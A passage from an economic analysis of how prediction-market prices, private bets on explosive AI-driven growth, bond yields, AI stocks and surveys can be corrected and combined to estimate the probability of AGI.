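| 2 | 33% | 50% | 80% |

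The first row is for a single year of 15% growth instead of 2%, with consumption growing at the same rate. Because the bet settles as soon as BEA publishes a qualifying quarter, this may be close to a winner's situation on the day of payment. But a winner who expects several more years of such growth can spend more right away, and so will already value an extra dollar less. The last row corresponds to about six years of 15% growth instead of 2%.

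If both sides expect the boom to double their consumption and γ is 2, the fast-growth side must think the boom more likely than not. Moll and Ho need only think it less likely than not, so either could put the chance at 45% and still find the bet attractive. A higher threshold makes the bet stronger evidence that the fast-growth side is optimistic but weaker evidence that Moll and Ho are sceptical. The bet doesn't show how far either side's belief is from the threshold.

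The bet's 4-to-1 odds are the terms that five people were willing to accept, and third parties cannot change them by trading, as they could on an exchange. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sided with Moll, but the odds stayed the same.

### What the terms of the bet correct

Measuring growth from the previous peak prevents a recovery from a depression from counting as explosive growth. If a depression cut output per person by 13%, a full recovery within a year would be 15% growth from the bottom, even if AI contributed nothing. Under the agreed rule, output has to reach 15% above the old peak. Without that rule, part of the 20% probability would have reflected the chance of a deep slump and a quick rebound.

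Another clause counts only human beings in the population, even if official statistics later include AI systems. Otherwise, adding a billion digital workers to the denominator could mask a boom in output per person. But output per person would also jump if many people died while machines kept production going. Survivors who had bet on fast growth would then win, perhaps when they badly needed the money.

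The bettors don't put their stakes in escrow, so each can keep the money invested until the result is known, and only the loser pays. On Kalshi, both sides pay at the start. Betting without escrow therefore removes most of the settlement discount. If both possible payments came on the same day, the discount would reduce them equally and wouldn't affect the comparison between them.

Early settlement breaks that symmetry slightly. Suppose a win for the fast-growth side would pay out in 2031 on average, three years before the other side could collect. If R is 1 and bettors can earn 3% a year above inflation, the threshold falls from 20% to about 19%.

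Without escrow, however, the winner has to rely on the loser to pay. If there is a 20% chance that the loser can't or won't pay after a boom, the break-even probability for the fast-growth side rises from 20% to 24%. The risk of extinction raises it in the same way.

All stakes rise with the US consumer price index, so the bet pays the same purchasing power in every outcome, whereas a Kalshi share pays one dollar regardless of inflation. But someone whose real income has doubled has less use for an extra $40,000, even adjusted for inflation, so the table still applies.

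MacAskill's case is different again, because if he wins, Moll must send the $40,000 to a charity working on AI safety or existential risk. MacAskill's R then depends on how much good the charity could do with that money during a boom, compared with what his $10,000 would do without one. If the charity could do twice as much good per dollar, R is 2 and his threshold is 11%. If the boom had already brought the field ample funding, or if the dangerous period had passed, R could be far below 1. MacAskill staked a sixth of the money on his side, and Albanie and Cohen would receive cash, so the same odds may reflect quite different beliefs.

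Robinhood's *US real GDP growth in 2034*, which covers the year after the bet ends, offers a rough check on the 20%. Its five most expensive bins all covered growth of 3.0% or lower. The most expensive, zero or below, cost 16 cents, and the fifth, 1.1–1.5%, cost 10 cents. If the contract has the same top bin as the 2030 one, growth above 6%, that bin cost at most 10 cents. But if explosive growth had a 20% chance of starting by 2033, and would continue once it started, the bin should be worth about 20 cents to a trader with an R of 1.

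A price of 10 cents is consistent with a 20% belief if R is 0.44, which the formula gives for a consumption ratio of 1.5 and γ of 2. But traders may think that explosive growth has less than a 20% chance, or that it wouldn't last. The 10-cent price also deserves little weight because other prices in the market are odd. The bin containing CBO's forecast of 1.8% was not among the top five, although the bins on either side of it were.

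### Caplan's bets on the world economy

The economist Bryan Caplan has made two similar bets on gross world product, the sum of all countries' GDP. One is with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Under the terms in Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year up to 2044, real gross world product is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Both amounts rise with consumer prices.

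A fourfold rise over twenty years requires average growth of 7.2% a year. This is less than half the rate in the Moll bet, but the world economy would have to sustain it for two decades, or grow much faster for a shorter time.

With R at 1, the odds of 5 to 1 give a threshold of about 17%. But Karnofsky can win in a very rich world or a very poor one. Suppose the world economy would otherwise grow by 3% a year and reach 1.8 times its 2024 level by 2044. With γ at 2 and consumption moving with output, R is about 0.2 in the rich world and 13 in the poor one. Karnofsky's threshold would be 49% if he expected to win only in the rich world, 3% if he thought the two worlds equally likely, and 17% if about 6% of his chance of winning came from the poor one.

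The low figure assumes that Caplan could still pay after world output had halved. The stakes are also void if either man dies before the bet resolves, although the bet would still have an official winner. Even so, the odds are almost useless as a probability of explosive growth because the bet combines a boom and a catastrophe.

Caplan's other bet is with Matthew Barnett, who argues that an AI workforce could expand very quickly because people can copy software cheaply and build computers faster than they can raise children. Caplan expects bottlenecks to stop this, above all political ones such as building permits. Barnett wins if world product exceeds its previous yearly peak by 30% in any year before 2043. The odds are again 4 to 1, but the stakes are tied to the S&P 500 stock index. If Caplan loses, he pays whatever $2,000 invested in the index in July 2023 is worth by then, and if Barnett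 loses, he pays the same for $500. Caplan explains in *Explosive Growth Bet* that a fixed $2,000 would be a trivial sum in 2043 if Barnett were right.

This is direct evidence that some bettors think about what a dollar will be worth after a boom, though the previous section left open whether traders on Kalshi and Polymarket do. If the index would be A times as high with explosive growth as without it, the threshold becomes 1/(1 + 4RA). For a bettor with an R of 0.25, as in the 50% cell of the table, an index twice as high would lower the threshold to 33%, and one four times as high would bring it back to 20%.

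### Would GDP show an AI boom?

So far, the AI boom has appeared in GDP mainly as investment. In the third quarter of 2026, the US economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% and investment in information processing equipment grew at 37.4%, according to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). A data centre counts as a final good because a firm will use it for years, but most of its output may not count directly. If a bank buys AI services to process loans, GDP includes them only through the value of the bank's services to its customers.

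The economist Anton Korinek thinks measured GDP could hide even a very large change. In *Comments on GWP Growth*, his review of a report on explosive growth, he considered an economy in which AI systems use much of what is produced. Their electricity and maintenance count as intermediate goods, which GDP leaves out. If their demand made energy more expensive for people, real human GDP might even fall. One of his central scenarios was an AI take-off in which measured GDP nearly stagnates.

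He compares it to two islands. People on one sell oil to AIs on the other and buy services in return. The AIs' technology improves enormously each year, but their services are only a small part of what people buy, so human GDP grows modestly.

As a hypothetical example of how strong the effect is, suppose AI services make up 5% of spending, their quantity doubles every year as their price halves, and everything else grows by 1%. BEA averages growth measured at the old prices with growth measured at the new ones, so it would report a little under 5%. AI services would need to make up about 18% of spending for reported growth to reach 15%. If their price fell so fast that people spent a shrinking share of their income on them, reported growth would slow even as the services kept improving.

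This gives a forecaster who cares about AI's abilities a reason to adjust growth odds upwards. If f is zero and h is 50%, a 20% chance of measured explosive growth implies a 40% chance that AI transforms production. A forecaster interested in human living standards has less to correct, since output that never reaches people shouldn't count. R also needs less correction, because a boom confined to the AIs' island wouldn't make the winner of a bet much richer.

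Ordinary statistical errors matter less at such high thresholds. BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 4th Quarter and Year 2025* (2026), which a government shutdown delayed by three weeks, put growth in the last quarter of 2025 at an annual rate of 1.4%. The second estimate halved that rate to 0.7%, but this changed the level of GDP by less than 0.2%. It also lowered growth for the whole year from 2.2% to 2.1%, too late to affect Kalshi's contracts. Under the Moll bet, the parties wait for BEA's third estimate if growth comes out between 14.5% and 15.5%, and a neutral arbiter decides the outcome if BEA abandons the series.

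Other bets are designed to count growth that GDP might miss. Before betting with Caplan, Barnett made a larger bet with Ted Sanders, which Barnett also wins if the world's energy consumption rises 30% above its previous peak. That measure would include the power used by machines that work only for other machines. Karnofsky and Caplan agreed to judge world product "conceptually, as opposed to officially", so that factories run by AIs in outer space would count even if no statistical agency included them. Under the terms of the bet, Caplan would estimate what those factories produce, and he would owe Karnofsky $5,000 if the answer were high enough.

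## How well have past prices matched outcomes, and can that record correct new ones?

Another way to correct a price is to check how often contracts at that price have paid out. If 13-cent contracts have paid out 8% of the time, a reader can replace 13% with 8% without knowing why the price was wrong. This works only if the new contract resembles the old ones, and few past contracts resemble those on AGI.

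### What a calibration slope measures

Researchers measure calibration by grouping settled contracts by price and comparing each group's price with the share that paid out. They often summarise the result with a straight line in log-odds:

log-odds(p) = a + b × log-odds(π),

where π is the price and p is how often contracts at that price paid out. Prices match outcomes if a is 0 and b is 1. The number b is the calibration slope. When it is above 1, prices sit too close to 50 cents, so unlikely events cost too much and likely ones too little (the favourite-longshot bias). When b is below 1, prices are too extreme.

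If a is 0 and the slope b is 1.3, a price of 13 cents becomes a probability of about 8%. The odds are 0.13/0.87, or 0.149, and their logarithm is −1.90. Multiplying by 1.3 gives −2.47, which converts back to odds of 0.084, or about 8%. The same values of a and b turn 87 cents into 92% and leave 50 cents at 50%.

The number a moves every price in the same direction. The earlier correction for the value of a dollar is this formula with b = 1 and a = −log R. For a cheap contract, a modest a can matter as much as the slope b. With b = 1.3, a price of 13 cents becomes 6.5% if a is −0.2 and 9.4% if a is +0.2.

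### How far prices have been off

*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) gives the most detailed slopes and covers 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. On Kalshi, the average slope rose from 0.99 for trades in the last hour before closing to 1.32 for trades more than a month before closing. The table shows the slopes for those early trades and how each would change a 13-cent price if *a* were 0.

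| Subject | Kalshi slope | 13 cents becomes | Polymarket slope | 13 cents becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.73 | 4% | 1.08 | 11% |
| Sports | 1.74 | 4% | 1.34 | 7% |
| Cryptocurrency | 1.36 | 7% | 1.07 | 12% |
| Weather | 1.37 | 7% | – | – |
| Finance and economics | 1.20 | 9% | – | – |
| Entertainment | 0.96 | 14% | – | – |

The record has no technology category. Traders on the two exchanges have priced an OpenAI announcement at about the same level, but the two slopes for politics would correct a 13-cent price to 4% on one exchange and 11% on the other, so at least one of the slopes must be wrong for this event.

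The slopes are also less precise than they would be if the millions of trades were independent, because many trades concern the same event and share its outcome. Allowing for this made Le's standard errors about 50 times larger, and roughly half of the variation between slopes was noise. Even within politics, slopes on Kalshi varied with the time left, from 1.53 to 2.87 for Electoral College contracts and from 0.54 to 1.64 for Trump administration contracts.

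Still, long-dated political contracts were already priced too close to 50 cents in the 2000s. In Page and Clemen's Intrade data from 2002 to 2007, political contracts at 20 cents paid out 10.9% of the time and those at 80 cents paid out 92.8%. With the intercept a set to 0, these figures imply slopes of about 1.5 and 1.8, close to the recent 1.73 on Kalshi. Page and Clemen suggest that political markets may attract more people who trade to move the price, but they did not test this.

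Bürgi and colleagues collected 313,972 prices from Kalshi, all within ten days of closing. Buyers of contracts priced at 10 cents or less lost more than 60% of their money on average after fees. The prices were off by far fewer percentage points. For example, a 5-cent contract that pays out 3% of the time loses 40% of the buyer's money, but its price is only 2 percentage points too high. The straight line that Bürgi and colleagues fitted to YES contracts gives a 13-cent contract about an 11.7% chance of paying out. Their line for economics contracts gives about 12.5%, with a wide margin of error.

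The bias may also be shrinking. The same line was less than half as steep in early 2025 as in 2024, so a correction based on old prices can go out of date.

On Polymarket, the direction of the bias can depend on how researchers average returns. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) examines 588 million trades. Shares bought for less than 10 cents lost 6.3% when every contract is weighted equally, but gained 4.1% when every event is, because cheap shares tended to do worse in events with many contracts. Weighting by dollars spent gives a loss of 19.3%, with a confidence interval from −47% to +8%.

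### A slope that jumps before the end

In *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, Moshrefi (2026) analyzed 23 million Kalshi trades on basketball, baseball and ice hockey games in spring 2026 and found that calibration can change a great deal during a contract's life. Prices matched outcomes well between four hours and half an hour before the end of a game. In the last ten minutes, the calibration slope was 1.62 for basketball, 2.05 for baseball and 4.56 for hockey. Hockey contracts priced between 10 and 40 cents in that period almost never paid out.

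Moshrefi suggests that people who hold losing bets pay too much for the other side to limit their losses. That would make favourites too expensive, but in the data they were too cheap.

A simpler explanation is that the last ten minutes of a hockey game can be identified only once the game is over. If the losing team scores a late equaliser, the game goes to overtime, and trades from just before the goal no longer fall in the last ten minutes. The trades left in that group come mostly from games in which the losing team failed to equalise. Cheap contracts would then look overpriced even if every trader had judged the odds correctly.

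Contracts with deadlines can create the same illusion. If an AGI contract closes as soon as a company announces AGI, a trade can count as "a year before closing" only if no announcement came during that year. Such trades will end in NO more often than their prices imply, even if those prices were fair. Gebele and Matthes also count back from the actual closing date, which may make long-dated NO shares look cheaper in their data than they were.

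### Why do unlikely events cost too much?

Whether the bias carries over to AGI depends on its cause. One possible cause is that people overestimate small chances. Bürgi and colleagues could reproduce Kalshi's returns only with a model in which the average belief lies about 9% of the way from the true probability to 50%. They call this bias modest, but it means that the average trader puts a 5% chance at about 9%. Without it, the people who post offers would have made their largest profits on cheap contracts, but they lost money on them.

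The errors on Polymarket don't fit this explanation so well. People are supposed to misjudge very small and very large chances most, yet Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that prices below 10 cents were off by at most about half a percentage point, while prices between 35 and 40 cents were too high by 5.9 points.

Some buyers may simply enjoy a small chance of a large win. The tenth of Polymarket accounts with the strongest record of buying cheap shares made 26.6% of the next month's purchases below 10 cents, so a taste for long shots persists. These accounts lost 22% on those purchases, and other accounts lost 20%. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe take the similar losses as evidence against the gambling explanation, but this evidence is weak because gamblers who push up a price make it worse for everyone who buys at it. We would therefore expect equal losses even if the gambling explanation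 were right.

Trading costs are also a larger percentage of the price for cheap contracts. Under Kalshi's old fee, a buyer paid about a third of a cent on either a 5-cent or a 95-cent contract, which is nearly 7% of the first price and less than 0.4% of the second. But people who posted offers on Kalshi paid no fee and still lost 9.64% on average, compared with 31.46% for those who accepted offers.

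The gap between the bid and the ask had a larger effect on Polymarket. Counting every contract equally, buyers of cheap shares lost 31.2% when they accepted a seller's price and 3.5% when they posted a bid and waited. A reader can remove some of this error by using the midpoint between the bid and the ask instead of the last trade price.

Locked-up money is the remaining possible explanation. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) points out that at low prices, waiting costs sellers of YES more than buyers.

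Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe tested whether cheap shares lose money because betting against them locks up cash. They looked at Polymarket events in which only one outcome can win and the exchange lets a single dollar back a YES share on every outcome. Betting against an unlikely outcome takes less cash in these events, so if lock-up caused the losses, cheap shares should lose less. They lost 7.8%, compared with 5.9% elsewhere. This suggests that lock-up isn't the only cause, but it doesn't rule lock-up out, because the two groups contain different kinds of events.

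The corrections in earlier sections already account for some of these causes. A slope estimated from long-dated contracts includes the effect of locked-up money, so a reader who adjusts an AGI price for the wait and then applies Le's long-dated slope will correct for that effect twice.

### Carrying a slope over to AGI

Le tried to predict the slopes for one subject from those for the others, and the predictions were poor. Applying a slope from elections and sport to AGI is the same kind of prediction, but for a less familiar subject. Sport also dominates any pooled figure, since it makes up roughly 90% of Kalshi's trading volume, according to Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026). *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) warns that pooling prices and time horizons can hide errors that run in opposite directions.

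The contracts in the record are also much shorter than those on AGI before 2030. None of the Intrade markets that Page and Clemen studied lasted longer than 649 days. Le's longest category covers everything beyond a month, so it groups a five-week contract with one that runs for years.

The multi-year contracts that have settled are also a biased sample. A contract on whether an announcement will happen before 2030 can settle before then only as YES. A study of settled contracts would therefore count the early YES outcomes and omit the contracts that are still open, which makes YES look underpriced.

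More data on AGI itself will come very slowly. Suppose a reader wants to know whether a price of 13 cents means a probability of 13% or 8%. If OpenAI makes no announcement before the deadline, that outcome had an 87% chance under the first reading and 92% under the second, so it favours the lower figure by only 1.06 to 1. The difference would reach two standard errors only after about 180 unrelated events at that price. Contracts with different AGI deadlines don't help much, because one company's decision can settle all of them.

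Past calibration also gives almost no information about R. Like the average shift that Yang estimated, a calibration slope estimated from sport and election markets mostly reflects traders' habits, so any correction for R has to be made in addition to the calibration correction.

For expensive contracts, the past record doesn't show whether to correct prices up or down. A slope of 1.3 turns the 71-cent price for any company announcing AGI before 2030 into a probability of 76%. But Bartlett and O'Hara found that Kalshi traders bet too heavily on YES in markets that mostly settle NO. If traders do the same here, the intercept a is negative, which would pull the 71 cents down.

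Growth contracts have a further problem, because a slope correction adjusts each price as if it came from a separate yes-or-no question. Suppose all 14 bins of Kalshi's 2030 growth contract cost 7.1 cents. The finance slope of 1.20 would cut each bin to 4.4%, for a total of only 62%. Scaling the total back to 100% would return each bin to 7.1%, undoing the correction.

Prices in a market that divides GDP growth into bins may well be wrong. Page and Clemen cite experiments in which people start by giving every listed outcome an equal chance and then adjust too little. If traders do the same, splitting the top bin into several would raise the total price of high growth even with no news about the economy.

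### The record of AI contracts

Contracts on model releases and benchmark scores are a closer comparison than election contracts. The nearest group with a published record is the "Tech" category in Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's Polymarket data. It had 3,656 settled contracts by the end of March 2026, less than 1% of the study's total. They cover about a thousand events at most, and the study doesn't count AI contracts separately.

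Shares in this category that cost less than 10 cents lost 20.7% on average when every contract counts equally, with a confidence interval from 5.6% to 35.7%. Weighting by dollars gives a loss of 18.9%, with a confidence interval that includes zero. If the 20.7% loss applied to an 8-cent share, the true chance would be 6.3%, which corresponds to a slope of 1.1. With the same slope, a price of 13 cents would imply an 11% chance. These corrections are rough because the average share under 10 cents, across all categories, cost only 1.2 cents.

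A slope between 1.0 and 1.3 therefore seems reasonable for an AI contract, which means a 13-cent price implies a probability of 8–13%. The slope of 1.73 for Kalshi's political markets is much harder to justify, because the comparable figure on Polymarket is 1.08.

Forecasts made without money at stake provide some older evidence. In response to a claim that its forecasts were close to chance, Metaculus reviewed its settled AI questions and found that the forecasts clearly beat simple baselines. It reported a Brier score of 0.207 on the yes-or-no questions, where always answering 50% would score 0.25. But a Brier score doesn't show whether the forecasts were too close to 50% or consistently too low.

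There is some evidence that past forecasts of AI progress were too low. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which the researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI benchmark scores. Both AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) expected too little progress. On MATH, a test of competition mathematics, the actual score was near the top of the range they had thought possible. By the second year the AI experts' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters still expected too little progress.

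If traders make the same mistake, YES shares on AI milestones will be too cheap, so *a* will be positive. A slope of 1.3 lowers 13 cents to 8%, and an *a* of 0.57 would raise it back to 13%. None of these studies estimated *a* for AI contracts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent forecasting tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away. These tournaments could supply the missing data much sooner than AGI contracts will.

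## Can bonds, stocks and expert surveys reveal the size of the correction?

The price of an AGI contract depends on both the probability of AGI and R, so that price alone can't determine both. Combining it with a second price that depends on the same two numbers might. Government bonds are the obvious source of a second price, because they pay the same amount whether or not AGI arrives, and investors hold trillions of dollars' worth of them.

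### Why AGI should raise interest rates

A bond's real yield is its annual return above inflation. The US government sells some bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices, so anyone can look up real yields for the next 5, 10 or 30 years. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, in *AGI and the EMH*, argued in early 2023 that these yields would be much higher if investors expected AGI soon. (EMH stands for the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect all public information.)

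They start from a standard equation, the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σg.

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the growth rate of consumption, and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, partly because they may die before they can spend their savings. σ measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption to consumption that varies from year to year, and in the simplest models it equals γ.

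The rule describes someone deciding whether to save one more dollar, which would earn them interest of r by next year. A dollar next year is worth less to them than a dollar now, by about ρ because of impatience and the risk of death, and by a further σg because they will be richer. They stop adding to their savings when the interest just offsets both. With σ at 1 and ρ at 1%, growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

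An AI that might kill everyone would also raise interest rates, through ρ. Suppose you thought humanity had a 50% chance of dying out within a year. If you borrowed $10 at no interest, you would repay only $5 on average, so you would want to borrow more. You would stop wanting to borrow more only when the rate reached 100%.

Chow and colleagues put numbers into a model of this kind, basing the yearly chance of AGI on forecasts by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which add up to about 45% by 2043. They assumed AGI would have a 15% chance of causing extinction and an 85% chance of raising growth to 30% a year. The model gives a 30-year real yield of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if AGI were impossible. The actual yield at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. They concluded that either AGI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or investors were making an enormous mistake.

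The table shows how much different forecasts add to the 30-year yield in their model:

| Chance of AGI | Addition to the 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

Real yields in their data had never gone above 5%, so it is hard to believe that investors in 2022 held either of the last two forecasts and priced bonds as the model assumes. The first two forecasts are much harder to rule out, because even with no chance of AGI, the model's yield was 1.2 percentage points higher than the actual one. That error is larger than the effect of a 20% chance of AGI by 2043.

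The evidence for the rule is moderate. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, high real yields tended to come before years of faster growth, though the data cover only a few decades and the four economies are linked. Chow and colleagues found almost no evidence on how yields respond to extinction risk. The closest evidence they cite concerns individuals, such as people in Malawi who saved more after a new AIDS therapy raised their life expectancy.

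### Can investors expect AGI and still accept low yields?

Trammell replied that low yields are compatible with any probability of explosive growth, even one close to 100%. One reason is that new products might keep an extra dollar valuable, so people would still want to save.

Trammell's other reason is uncertainty. An extra dollar is worth little to a saver who becomes very rich, though never less than zero, but its value to one who becomes very poor may be almost unlimited. A small chance of poverty can therefore outweigh a large chance of riches. Investors may also save more if they think AI will enrich a few other people at their expense. Chow and colleagues had tried adding a 20% chance that growth would stop altogether by 2053, which cut the effect of AGI on the yield from about 3 points to 2.1. They didn't include the chance of a fall in living standards, which would have cut the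 effect further.

R makes the objection easy to state. Take a bond that pays $1 on the contract's deadline, and let b be its price today divided by what it would cost if AGI had no chance of arriving by then. The dollar has a relative value of 1 without AGI and R with it, so

b = 1 − p + pR.

If R is 1, b is 1 for every value of p. In the earlier example with γ at 4, R was 1 when AGI had a 27% chance of cutting the trader's consumption by a quarter and otherwise raised it by half. If such traders set bond prices, yields would be the same whether they thought AGI was impossible or certain.

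Trammell still regards low yields as some evidence that most investors don't expect AGI soon, because he thinks a dollar would probably lose value in a boom. But this evidence is only as strong as that guess about R.

### Using the bond and the contract together

An AGI contract can supply what the bond lacks. Its price is π = pR / (pR + 1 − p), and the bottom of that fraction is b. So pR = πb. Subtracting this from b leaves 1 − p = (1 − π)b, and therefore

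p = 1 − (1 − π)b.

The formula no longer contains R, so using it doesn't require estimating γ, how much richer people would be, or the risk of extinction. Trammell's objection doesn't undermine the formula either. If R is 1, the bond provides no information, but then the contract's price needs no correction for R.

The formula does need b, which nobody can observe, because it depends on what yields would be if AGI were impossible. Suppose a contract on AGI within ten years costs 15 cents, after corrections for wording and locked-up money. The actual ten-year real yield was 2.78% in late November 2026, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026), a German article on US government bonds. The table shows what follows from different guesses about the yield without AGI:

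| Ten-year real yield if AGI were impossible | Implied R | Implied probability of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.78% | 0.41 | 30% |
| 1.78% | 0.59 | 23% |
| 2.78% | 1 | 15% |
| 3.78% | 2.6 | 6% |

An error of one percentage point in the guess changes the answer by 7 to 9 points, which is small compared with the 5% to 47% range that the earlier correction gave for the displaced and enriched traders. However, the calculation assumes the same kind of person sets both prices. Pension funds and foreign governments buy many of the bonds, and they may expect very different things from AGI than people who bet on Kalshi do.

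### Why are real yields so high in 2026?

Real yields have risen a lot since Chow and colleagues wrote. The 30-year real yield went from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 3.19% in late November 2026. The auction of ten-year inflation-linked bonds on 19 November had the highest real yield of any such auction since July 2002, according to *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026).

In the 2023 model, a rise of 1.6 points in the 30-year yield would correspond to a 20% to 45% chance of AGI by 2043. But in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March, Halperin attributed most of the rise to monetary policy and the fight against inflation. The 30-year yield was then 2.75%, which he said was still far below what investors would demand if they expected growth of 30% a year. He also thought that an expectation of 5% growth would be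 hard to detect in interest rates.

Yields may have risen for other reasons. The large technology companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August 2026, about twice as much as in all of 2025. Investors interviewed by Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, said this borrowing was pushing yields up. They also mentioned government deficits, strong growth and expected increases in central bank rates. The economist Robin Brooks mainly blames the US budget deficit. In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (2026), he points out that long-term yields hardly moved when AI stocks fell sharply in early November, and takes this as evidence that the AI boom had not been driving yields.

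Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, tested several explanations for the rise in the neutral real rate, the short-term rate that investors expect once temporary disturbances have passed. This rate has risen by about a percentage point since 2020. They added up its changes in the three days around each piece of news. News about government budgets accounted for about a fifth of the rise, and the rate fell around AI news. They call the rest of the rise a puzzle.

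A deficit raises yields whether or not AGI arrives, so the guess about yields without AGI should include its effect. Suppose AGI had no effect on yields in 2022 but explains the whole rise in the ten-year yield since then, from 1.6% to 2.78%. The 15-cent contract would then imply a probability of 24%. If deficits and central banks explain the whole rise instead, the implied probability is 15%. Data-centre borrowing is harder to assign, because companies might have borrowed much of the money to build ordinary AI products even if everyone thought AGI was impossible.

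### What bonds do when a new model comes out

Looking at changes over a few weeks avoids most of this problem, since government deficits don't usually change because an AI company releases a model. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) examined US bond yields before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. In the July 2026 version, they found that yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

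They compared the falls with those around thousands of sets of random dates. For the 15 trading days on either side of a release, random dates would produce a result this strong about 4% of the time, after adjusting for the many kinds of bonds tested. With 30 days on either side, the figure was 13%. A second test, which shifted the bond data in time, gave 8% and 15%. The result is therefore fairly strong for the shorter period and inconclusive for the longer one.

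Andrews and Farboodi also sorted the releases by how Metaculus's median forecast for the arrival of general AI changed around each one. The forecast date moved earlier for 17 releases and later for 13. Yields fell clearly only in the first group, so good news about AI progress went with lower yields, the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' model predicts.

The change in bond prices after a release gives a rough estimate of R. Since b = 1 + p(R − 1), news that raises p also raises bond prices if R is above 1. When a ten-year yield falls by 0.1 percentage points, the bond's price rises by about 1%. If a release caused that rise by increasing investors' probability of AGI within ten years by 2 percentage points, R would be about 1.5. If it increased the probability by only 1 point, R would be about 2. In either case, the price of an AGI contract would be higher than the probability of AGI,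 if the same investors set that price.

That estimate assumes that a release changes only the probability of AGI. It may also change what investors think AGI would be like, or what they expect of the economy before then. Andrews and Farboodi discuss several ways to read the falls in yields:

- In a simple model in which all households share every risk, each release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. Added up over 30 releases, the first figure comes to 1.5 points, most of the economy's normal growth rate, which is hard to believe.
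- AI may move wealth away from the people who set bond prices. They would then save more because they expect to be poorer, even though the economy as a whole grows faster. R would be above 1 for them.
- AI may enrich people who save most of what they gain, and their savings push yields down. In that case R could be below 1 even though yields fell.
- Faster growth may make US government debt safer. As The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* explains, tax revenue responds to growth far more than spending does.

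If the last reading were right, the bond would be a poor measure of R, because the chance of being repaid in full would depend on AI. But the cost of insuring against a US government default hardly changed around the time of the releases, which is evidence against that reading. Andrews and Farboodi say they can't tell from their data which of the other readings is right.

Bond prices could show that a change in the risk of extinction doesn't explain everything. Extinction would make an ordinary bond and an inflation-linked bond that mature on the same day equally worthless, so a change in that risk shouldn't affect the ratio of their prices. For long maturities, the ratio rose around the releases.

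Bond yields also seem to depend on who gains from AI. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell when companies released closed models but rose when they released models that anyone could download. Investors may expect downloadable models to spread the gains more widely, though other explanations are possible.

Theory doesn't settle whether AGI would raise or lower interest rates. The economist Caleb Maresca has built two models that give opposite results. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, households compete to own more capital before AI takes over their work, and one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%. In the later model, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the interest rate on safe bonds falls almost to zero.

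### Why AI stocks are harder to read than bonds

A bond pays the same amount with or without AGI, but a share in an AI company does not. Leaving aside the wait, let a company be worth X₀ without AGI and X₁ with it. Its price should be

V = (1 − p)X₀ + pRX₁.

Suppose the company would be worth $100 a share without AGI and trades at $130. If AGI would make it worth $500 and R is 1, the extra $30 implies a 7.5% probability of AGI. If AGI would only double its value, the implied probability is 30%. If AGI would make it worth $500 but R is 0.2, the price would be $100 however likely AGI was, so no probability could explain the extra $30. Chen's displaced household buys AI stocks as insurance and has an R of 3.2. With that R and a value of $500 under AGI, the implied probability is only 2%.

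X₁ depends on the company's share of the gains, which is very uncertain. Chow and colleagues point out that a rival might build AGI first, perhaps one that has not yet sold shares to the public, or that a government might seize the profits. AGI might also raise interest rates so much that distant profits lose more value than they gain. Looking at more companies doesn't help investors, because each company has its own unknown X₁.

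Share prices also move for reasons that have little to do with AGI. Brooks links the fall in AI stocks in November 2026 to worries about permits and regulation for data centres, which would reduce profits even without AGI. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear response to 30 major model releases in either the S&P 500 index or the shares of Nvidia, whose chips several leading AI companies use. A probability of AGI would therefore be hard to derive from Nvidia's share price.

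### Subtracting the price from a survey

People who answer a survey don't receive a dollar that may be worth more or less after AGI, so their answers should contain no risk premium. If a survey gave the traders' true belief s, dividing the odds of the contract price by the odds of s would give

R = [π / (1 − π)] / [s / (1 − s)].

If the price is 15 cents, R is 0.41 when the survey answer is 30% and 1.6 when it is 10%. For ordinary growth, where Kalshi's prices have been close to professional forecasts, the method gives an R near 1, as it should.

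But correcting the 15-cent price with this R just returns the survey's estimate, so the price adds no information. The method is useful only if an R estimated from a contract with a matching survey can be applied to one without. That is risky because R depends on the deadline and the event.

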